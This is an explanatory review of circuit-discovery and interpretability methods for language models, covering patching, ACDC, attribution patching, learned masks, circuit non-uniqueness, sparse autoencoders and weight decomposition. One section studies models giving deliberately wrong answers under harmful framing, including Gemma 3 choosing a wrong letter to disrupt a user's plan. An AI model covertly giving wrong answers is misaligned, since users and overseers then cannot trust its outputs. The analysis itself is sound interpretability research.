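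Even within one task, the results depend on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first mentions of both names, they found all three with nearly every variant of the method.

They also compared swapping a word with adding random noise to its embedding, a cruder method. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, whereas noise left the attention split 26% to 21% between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs then recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removed the information, so Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible.

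For the subtraction example, a reasonable pair would be "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and "I believe 18 − 12 = 6", which have the same tone, length and grammar. Patching between them would still pick up any head that only copies digits. A third prompt that mentions 5 without giving it as the answer to 18 − 12, such as "The last answer was 5", would help separate copying from deference. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow contrasts like these for exploring, and a much wider range of prompts for confirming a circuit.

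### When one label covers several mechanisms

Researchers usually average their measurements over hundreds of prompt pairs, which assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four standard tasks: the name task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and "entity binding", in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what one box contains. They used GPT-2 small and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's logit difference it recovered:

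faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the logit difference with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the baseline, but scores can fall outside that range.

The researchers first mixed two tasks on purpose. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all of its edges were also in one or both of the single-task circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms. A researcher could not have known this from the high faithfulness scores alone. A cruder search method failed to reproduce the result on two of nine task pairs,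 so merging doesn't always happen.

The team then wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some added a third name or more boxes, some changed the word order or phrasing, and some replaced names with labels such as "Person X". These variants keep the rule that determines the answer, but not always the literal meaning. For example, in "John was given a drink by", Mary becomes the giver. For each variant, the team used 600 prompts to find a circuit, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from a related variant. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit performed worse than the related variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

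| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Some failures were large. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Others may have been modest, because the noise was typically only about 0.06. Most of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals reflect that task more than the other three. A one-way failure might mean only that the harder variant needs extra parts. The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs that failed in both directions.

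A difference in edges between two circuits does not show that they are separate mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised, but their edges worked across all the token groups, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. This fits the results from Rai and colleagues, in which circuits that transferred both ways shared about as many edges as circuits that transferred only one way.

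Rai and colleagues added a grouping step before the search, to find different mechanisms without labels for which variant each example belongs to. For each prompt, they estimated how much each edge mattered and recorded which edges together accounted for 99% of the total importance. They compressed each record to 20 numbers, grouped similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and searched for one circuit per group.

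When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. The results were weaker within a task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, at least 87% of examples were in a cluster made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits were clearly specialised in four of those seven cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than splitting the data at random. The team also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which nobody would know for sycophancy. The clusters are therefore best treated as guesses about where the mechanisms differ.

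### Wrong answers under harmful framing

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary study of withholding, where a model has information but doesn't give it. The researchers narrowed this to 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each question with and without an opening statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm. The model got all the questions right without the statement and 48.1% right with it.

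With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give. A model that always withheld the answer would score near zero, so the result looks more like interference than a reliable strategy, although a mix of deliberate errors and honest answers could produce the same average.

The researchers tested three explanations using features that a second network had learned to extract from the model's activations. Under the harmful framing, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. This is evidence against one of the explanations, that the framing changed which answer the model represented as true.

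Another possible explanation was that the model selected the right answer and a later layer flipped it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harmful framing, these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error arose before a later layer could flip the answer.

That left interference with the heads themselves. Features in a head's query and keys can strengthen or weaken the match between them. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer matches key features for correctness. Under harmful framing, a "refuse and redirect" query feature weakened the match with text that the model represented as harmful. This effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacted with the correctness features, so it seems to steer the heads away from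 harmful-looking text in general. The correct option presumably gets less attention because it is the one that would help the user do harm.

To test this causally, the researchers subtracted the refusal feature while the model was running, and accuracy recovered to 93%. It recovered just as much when they subtracted the feature only from the queries of some middle-layer attention heads. The second result is more convincing because that intervention left most of the model's other uses of the feature alone.

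Reducing the harm feature on the correct option should also have restored the answers, but it didn't do so consistently. Increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, and required changing more layers, and earlier ones. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm across many layers and features. Parts of the activations that the learned features didn't capture also interacted with the refusal feature. The study therefore identifies a component that controls the behaviour, but only partly explains that component's inputs.

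### What the narrow version leaves out

In conversation, a model can withhold information by refusing, answering vaguely, leaving out a step or changing the subject. A choice between two letters rules out most of these options. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of a similar dataset, in which the model was instructed to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it, so Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably compromising between refusing and following the format. Cooney and colleagues also found labelling errors in data of this kind.

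If Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing something similar, the Anthropic study explains how a tendency to refuse affects responses in a format that leaves no room for refusal, and it may explain little about concealment. The study's preliminary findings on other kinds of withholding also suggest this, because they involve cases where the model declines openly. On the same heads, the refusal feature also reduced attention to a user's list of medical symptoms in conversations where the model declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor. The study found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one.

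The base model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to be an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even under harmful framing. The researchers don't know whether the later training created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use. To find out whether the mechanism matters in open conversation, they would need to grade free-form replies to harmful requests and test whether subtracting the same feature changes what the model leaves out.

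## Finding circuits among attention heads and layers

Once researchers have a pair of prompts and a measure, they can search the model for a circuit. Most searches treat attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and look for the edges between them that matter. Each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and each input can read from the embedding and every component in an earlier layer. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

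The search methods differ in how many model runs they need to decide which edges to keep. In the counts below, one run means passing the whole set of prompts through the model once.

### Path patching

The version of path patching that Wang and colleagues used on the name task takes four runs to test one sending head against one receiver. Two are ordinary runs, one on the original prompt and one on the three-name prompt, and the other two do the patching. The ordinary runs can be reused, so testing all 144 heads against one receiver takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs. This takes little compute, but someone has to study the results and choose the next receiver.

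Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the technique into a test of an explicit hypothesis. The researcher lists the paths from input to output that are supposed to matter. The listed paths then receive the original prompt, and all the others receive a different one. If the list is right, the output should barely change. For a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, the output is

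f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

There are four copies of x, one for each path. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, a researcher changes only the x inside f₁(f₀(x)). The score compares the resulting change with the change from altering every path under study:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with unlisted paths altered) / (average change with all paths altered)

The team used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a small attention-only model with two layers. In that account, an induction head reads the current token directly for its queries and values, and depends on a previous-token head for its keys. On 100,000 passages of ordinary text, these paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%. The standard account clearly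 leaves out a lot, although the score is strict because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

Testing every path isn't feasible, because each layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2²⁴ (about 17 million) paths, even with each attention layer counted as a single unit.

### Removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. The algorithm starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces one incoming edge's activation with the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently before testing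 the next one. This takes one run per edge, or about 32,500 runs for GPT-2 small.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five component types in their circuit.

ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On the name task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. On two toy transformers built from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Conmy and colleagues caution that the circuits they used as the standard, which were found by hand, probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

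When edges are redundant, ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests them. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC removes whichever one it tests first and then keeps the other.

Extracting many circuits also takes a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to choose thresholds and extract their 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

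### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with a gradient estimate for each edge. This is edge attribution patching:

effect of patching an edge ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the measure

Researchers take the gradient at the clean activation. Suppose an edge carries the vector (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −0.3). The estimated effect of patching the edge is (−2, 0) · (0.5, −0.3) = −1, so patching should lower the logit difference by about 1. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects in absolute value.

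This method beat ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering the edges of hand-found circuits, although its estimates of patching effects were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects. A rough estimate is probably enough when a few edges have large effects and thousands have almost none, but when a behaviour depends on many small effects, errors of this size could easily reorder the whole ranking of edges. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the results in their test.

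The method also fails completely with some measures, such as KL divergence from the full model. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

The integrated-gradients version, usually called EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, give the score of an edge from component i to component j as

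score = (clean output of i − corrupted output of i) · (1/T) Σ gradient at j

The sum covers T inputs, which move in equal steps from the corrupted prompt's embeddings towards the clean prompt's. Kisako and colleagues used five steps. With 500 prompt pairs per task and models of up to 8 billion parameters, the calculation took about five GPU-hours per model and task.

### Learning which edges to keep

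The gradient methods score each edge separately, so the top-ranked edges may not work well together. Learned masks choose the edges jointly. Each edge e gets an adjustable number l_e, and a function σ turns this into a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Training adjusts all the gates at once to keep the behaviour while closing as many gates as possible:

loss = loss of the behaviour + λ × average gate

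A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the total compute depends on the number of steps.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this kind. Edge Pruning replaces the removed edges with corrupted or average activations. DiscoGP replaces them with zeros, so the circuit has to do the task without the rest of the model.

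Training so many gates risks building a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tried an earlier mask method on "reset" networks, which lack the trained model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. The method could still somewhat improve its score on these networks, so the researchers consider such methods somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

| Method | Cost for GPT-2 small | What the cost depends on |
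|---|---|---|
| ACDC | About 32,500 runs | Number of edges |
| Path patching | 290 runs per receiver | Number of heads, and the researcher's choice of receivers |
| Learned masks | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per training step | Length of training |
| EAP-IG with five steps | About 7 forward and 5 backward passes | Number of steps |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass | The same for any model |

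### From Chinchilla 70B to a shared benchmark

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early test of circuit analysis on a large model. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and in particular how it gets from identifying the right answer's text to producing its letter. Direct logit contributions, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at this size, and the team used them to find a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that influence the final choice.

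Explaining what these parts do was harder. The team found that the queries and keys of the "correct letter" heads partly represent an item's place in a list. This explained the heads' behaviour on normal questions, but only some of their behaviour when the options had randomised labels. Running the experiments on a large model was therefore already feasible in 2023, and the main difficulty was finding an explanation that held beyond the original prompts.

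Researchers now compare search methods on a shared benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component or edge. The benchmark measures each circuit's faithfulness, plots it against circuit size and takes the area under the curve, so a method does well if even its small circuits are faithful. The official ranking uses a private test set.

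According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG has the best average on this benchmark, with other gradient-based methods close behind. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition held on the benchmark, highlights two improvements: combining several methods or sets of scores, and dropping components with unstable contributions.

A method that does well on average can still find a poor circuit on a new task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on their copying task, at equal circuit sizes. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits got 88% to 96% of prompts right, while EAP-IG's got 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover even half of the full model's accuracy. The researchers suggest that picking the top-scoring edges independently can leave a set that doesn't connect the input to the output.

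### Different circuits for the same task

None of these methods checks whether another circuit would have done as well. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by searching for a circuit R and then searching again with a penalty on reusing its edges:

overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over every edge e in R

Chen and colleagues used DiscoGP, so every circuit had to work with all other edges set to zero. For the name task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. They describe this as close to chance. The overlap is tiny, but it is roughly double the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

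Another measurement is evidence against GPT-2 having two independent mechanisms for the name task. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the circuits were independent, the other one should have kept the model working, since more than 1,000 of its edges remained in place. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the edges outside both circuits interfere when one circuit is gone.

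The team then repeated the search to get 20 circuits with an average of 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the overlap penalty, still only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, so even random variation between searches produces very different circuits.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core, but one could also read it as evidence that they do.

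Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 shared edges reached over 90% accuracy on their own, so they look a lot like a core.

Searching within those 11 edges, the team found three that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. They form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head to the output. The next experiment removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

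| Edges removed | Accuracy on the name task |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Embedding to first MLP layer | 99.9% |
| First MLP layer to the head's values | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues say that a circuit can do without any one of the three edges, but not without two of them. Deleting all three from the circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded all three found no circuit above 80%. Such searches succeeded only after the team separated the prompts by name order. This fits the evidence from Rai and colleagues that one task label can cover several mechanisms.

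The three-edge circuit also shows why accuracy alone is weak evidence. Its head is one of the two negative name movers in the published circuit, which lower the score of any name they attend to. With no input to its keys, the head has to weight all positions equally, so it should lower the repeated name more than the name that appears once. That would be enough to solve the task, but Wang and colleagues found a different procedure in the intact model, where the name movers copy the right name to the output.

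Circuits found by other search methods also varied. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, the circuits averaged 353 edges but had 174 in common. Edge attribution patching selected different edges when the prompts used different names. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when training rewarded only the right answer, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the full model's output distribution.

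### Why so many circuits might exist

Chen and colleagues give a counting argument for why this should happen. Suppose each edge changes each output by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the circuit. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' effects, and different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum, just as 2 + 7 and 4 + 5 both make 9.

A hypothetical model with 100 edges has about 17 trillion possible circuits of ten edges. If each edge changes an output by at most 1, ten edges change it by between −10 and 10, which gives 201 possible values after rounding to the nearest 0.1. Five outputs then have 201⁵, or about 330 billion, possible combinations of values. Because there are about 50 times as many circuits as combinations, some circuits must match on all five outputs to within 0.1. A further count gives the conditions under which some matching pair must also share few edges.

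The proof leaves out normalisation and assumes that edges' effects add up without interacting. It also assumes that removing edges shifts the logits by less than half of the right answer's lead, since a larger shift could change the answer. The proof needs this last assumption to show that two circuits agree with the full model, because the counting shows only that they agree with each other.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of outputs grows. With a sixth output, the hypothetical model would have 66 trillion combinations, more than the number of circuits. Real models have far more edges, but real tests also have hundreds of prompts. The effects in the ablation table also don't look additive, since removing one edge does almost nothing, removing two does severe damage, and removing the third does no more. The argument makes alternative circuits plausible, but the experiments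 are better evidence that they exist.

### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that their 75 Pythia circuits perform the same computation despite having different edges. The circuits came from five groups of prompts, with three fresh samples per group for each model. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same group shared an average of 38.5% of their edges, compared with 36.6% for pairs from different groups. Most of the variation therefore came from the search and the sample, and very little from whether the tokens were common or rare.

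The variation made almost no difference to performance. Circuits did about as well on another sample's prompts as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The team also added the edges that appeared in only one group's circuits to the edges found in all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that group's prompts and 73 points on the other groups'. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. So the "rare-token edges", for example, were useful for copying in general.

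In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in a different group. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, as expected if the groups share an internal representation.

To check that its tests could detect differences between circuits, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and the other meant that it should ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the team's tests detected differences in both the edges and the function of the circuits. This makes the failure to find differences for common and rare tokens much more convincing, although that finding still comes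 mainly from one simple copying task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement.

The team also found that a scoring method used in many studies inflates the accuracy of circuits. The method keeps every outgoing edge of a component if at least one of its edges is in the circuit, which lets information flow through edges that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five groups had an accuracy of about 12% when the team kept only those edges and about 97% under the looser rule, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

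### How both results can be true

Suppose a computation has five steps, and the model has ten interchangeable connections for each step. A search that keeps one connection per step can return any of 100,000 circuits. Two randomly chosen circuits would share no connections 59% of the time, even though both carry out the same five steps. Ordinary searches would tend to pick the strongest connections, so their circuits would overlap somewhat, as in the Pythia study. An overlap penalty would push a search towards the weaker connections, as in the GPT-2 study.

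Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that their paired circuits share many more components than edges, so the circuits differ mostly in how their components connect.

But this may not be the whole explanation. The three-edge circuit seems to use a different procedure from the published one, so some of the 20 circuits might too. Accuracy and overlap can't show whether they do. That would take tests like those in the Pythia study, which swap internal activations and check whether the output changes accordingly.

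The two studies also remove edges differently. Setting edges to zero puts a model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and a circuit that works in that state may not be the one that matters in the intact model. Conversely, when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits with zeros instead of corrupted activations, accuracy fell to near chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters. A circuit's faithfulness therefore depends on how everything else is removed.

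### Whether circuits recur across examples and differ between tasks

A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

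They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. To measure specificity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. They did the same for individual MLP neurons. With EAP-IG, the results were almost opposite:

| Units | Median share of an example's circuit covered | Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit |
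|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The same heads and layers recur across examples, but ablating one task's circuit hurts performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recur across examples. Preliminary results for learned features in one model resemble those for neurons.

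The low specificity is partly due to the small number of components. Gemma 2 2B has 234, so each example's circuit contains about 23 of them. MLP layers made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, so any two tasks will have similar circuits. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

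The circuits differed more between search methods than between tasks. Li and Subramani repeated the search with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different backward signal. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Kisako and colleagues found much clearer separation between tasks by looking at edges. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models and kept the top 2.5% of edges. To compare two tasks, they ran one task's prompts through the other task's circuit, with corrupted activations on every edge outside it. Circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words performed each other's tasks fairly well. Circuits for arithmetic and for grammar mostly couldn't perform each other's tasks, even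 when both tasks required working out which parts of an expression or sentence belong together.

The two studies are compatible, because tasks can share most of their components and still connect those components in different ways. Their methods also differed. Li and Subramani tested what breaks when a circuit is missing, while Kisako and colleagues tested what a circuit can do without the rest of the model. If every task needs a particular MLP layer, removing a circuit that contains it will harm other tasks too, but that does not make the circuit sufficient for them.

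The transfer results are more informative than the overlap between edges. Two good circuits for the same task can overlap by only 4%, so low overlap between arithmetic and grammar circuits is weak evidence of separation by itself. Kisako and colleagues also note that a few shared edges may matter a great deal. Some of the separation depended on circuit size. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate reasonably well, probably because it included 2.5% of the model's edges, which was more than spelling required.

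### What a researcher can conclude from one circuit

The edges in a faithful circuit are enough to reproduce a measured output on certain prompts when the values on all other edges are replaced in a particular way. If removing the circuit also destroys the behaviour, at least some of its edges matter in the full model. A faithful circuit is a reasonable place to start looking for a mechanism, but the edges left out may still be used, and another search might return a different circuit.

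Some precautions take little effort compared with interpreting a circuit. Repeating the search with new samples and a different testing order shows which edges are stable. In the Pythia study, keeping only the edges that appeared in most repeats raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Scoring only the selected edges avoids the inflation described above, and training masks to match the full output distribution seems to make the masks more repeatable. Running the circuit on other tasks, and ablating it there, shows whether it does anything specific.

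These precautions matter most when comparing two behaviours. Two searches on flattery alone might return edges that differ as much as those found for flattery and for agreeing with a false claim, so a difference between the two behaviours' edges isn't evidence of two mechanisms. The researcher would need to show that each circuit fails on the other behaviour's prompts, and that circuits from repeated searches on one behaviour don't fail on each other's prompts.

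## Choosing the unit of explanation: neurons, learned features or weights

Most attention heads and MLP layers serve several behaviours, so a circuit made of them shows roughly where a model computes something but often not what each part contributes. For more detail, researchers can use a finer unit: the model's neurons, features that a second network learns from the activations, or small pieces of the weight matrices.

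A unit of explanation is useful if we can say briefly when it is active and what it does, and if explaining a behaviour takes only a few such units. A unit can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. A pixel can be described by its position and colour, but a picture of a face takes thousands of pixels. A circuit may need only two or three MLP layers, but nobody can say in a sentence what one of those layers does.

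### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a dictionary with far more entries than the model has dimensions might give each feature its own entry. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

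The vector f holds one number per feature, its activation. The function g traditionally sets negative numbers to zero, and training leaves most features inactive on any one token. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the W matrices and b vectors to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for feature activity. Suppose x is (2, 1) and the dictionary has one feature along each axis. Using both features reconstructs x exactly with a total activation of 3, so the loss is 3λ. Using only the first leaves an error of 1 and a total activation of 2, so the loss is 1 + 2λ. If λ is above 1, dropping the second feature gives a lower loss. A stronger penalty therefore leaves fewer features to read, but they capture less of the activation. Some newer autoencoders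 keep only the most active features instead of penalising activity. This lets researchers set the average number of active features directly, but the trade-off remains.

Researchers have applied this method to very large models. In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized model, and found features for millions of concepts. According to *i am the golden gate bridge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the features respond to a concept in different languages and in both text and images. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4.

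It is less clear how much of the model's computation the features capture. Researchers can test this by replacing the model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that when OpenAI did this to GPT-4, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) had already estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. A circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which can degrade the model further.

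The way researchers report results can make this damage look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12 when researchers set a layer's output to zero (zero ablation) and to 2.5 when they insert an autoencoder. The autoencoder "recovers" 95% of the lost performance, even though that 0.5 increase in loss might undo most of the model's training. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study, agreed with Bushnaq that comparisons with zero ablation give misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it is also hard to find the right scaling curve for converting a loss into an amount of compute.

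In a circuit of features, the error term is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers often include it as a separate node, so the circuit may depend on something nobody can describe.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two further faults, absorption and splitting. In absorption, a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some of the inputs where the broader one should activate. For example, a dictionary might contain one feature for words that start with S and another for "snake". Training penalizes activating both on "snake" more than activating one, so the autoencoder may learn to leave the broad feature off for that word. The description "active on words that start with S" then has exceptions that are hard to guess, and ablating the broad feature does not affect them.

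In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues showed that this also happens in transcoders, which learn features that imitate an MLP layer's computation. They compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. A further check confirmed that the larger dictionaries were dividing up existing features instead of adding new ones.

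Feature splitting makes it hard to count the features behind an entangled behaviour. A small dictionary might have one feature for flattery, while a larger one might have separate features for flattery about poems, about code and about business plans. Each narrow feature could be easy to describe, but the number of features involved in flattery would depend on the size of the dictionary.

### Pieces of the weights

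Parameter decomposition breaks up the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

For an input x, component c contributes (v_c · x) u_c. The vector v_c determines what the component responds to, and u_c determines what it adds to the output. If v_c is (1, 0) and u_c is (0, 2), the component doubles the first coordinate of the input and adds the result to the second coordinate of the output. On the input (0, 5), it contributes nothing.

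A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. The team's method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), searches for a split in which each token needs as few components as possible. A helper network assigns every component an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. VPD then multiplies the component by a "mask", which can be any number from g to 1, and checks whether the model's output changes. A component with importance 1 therefore always stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk by any amount or removed, and the output should stay the same.

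Training minimises a sum of five terms:

loss = β₁ · adversarial error + β₂ · random error + β₃ · importance + β₄ · frequency + β₅ · remainder

The two error terms measure the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with masked weights. One uses random masks, and the other uses masks optimised to make that divergence as large as possible. The importance term adds up |g|ᵖ across all components and tokens, which pushes most importances towards zero. The frequency term penalises components that matter on many tokens, because otherwise two unrelated functions could end up in one component. The remainder term keeps the components' sum close to the original matrix.

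Testing many combinations of masks guards against the cancellation that makes ablation misleading. Suppose component A adds 1 to a logit and component B subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so neither would seem to matter if they were only removed together. VPD may also remove A alone, which shifts the logit, so it has to treat both as important.

The same rule discourages splitting. If VPD divided one real mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as important, the masks could switch on the other nine too, making the output much too large. When the team made eight times as many components available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

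The main experiment used a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The team split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which 9,972 had any real importance. Processing a token required an average of 205 of these, or about 2%. A ten-token prompt therefore involves about 2,000 component uses, which a researcher still has to prune to explain one behaviour.

The team used an intruder test to find out whether the components are describable. A judge model receives several texts on which a component is important, plus one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. The components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the team ignored importances below 0.1. They also reconstructed the model better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained both on the same objective.

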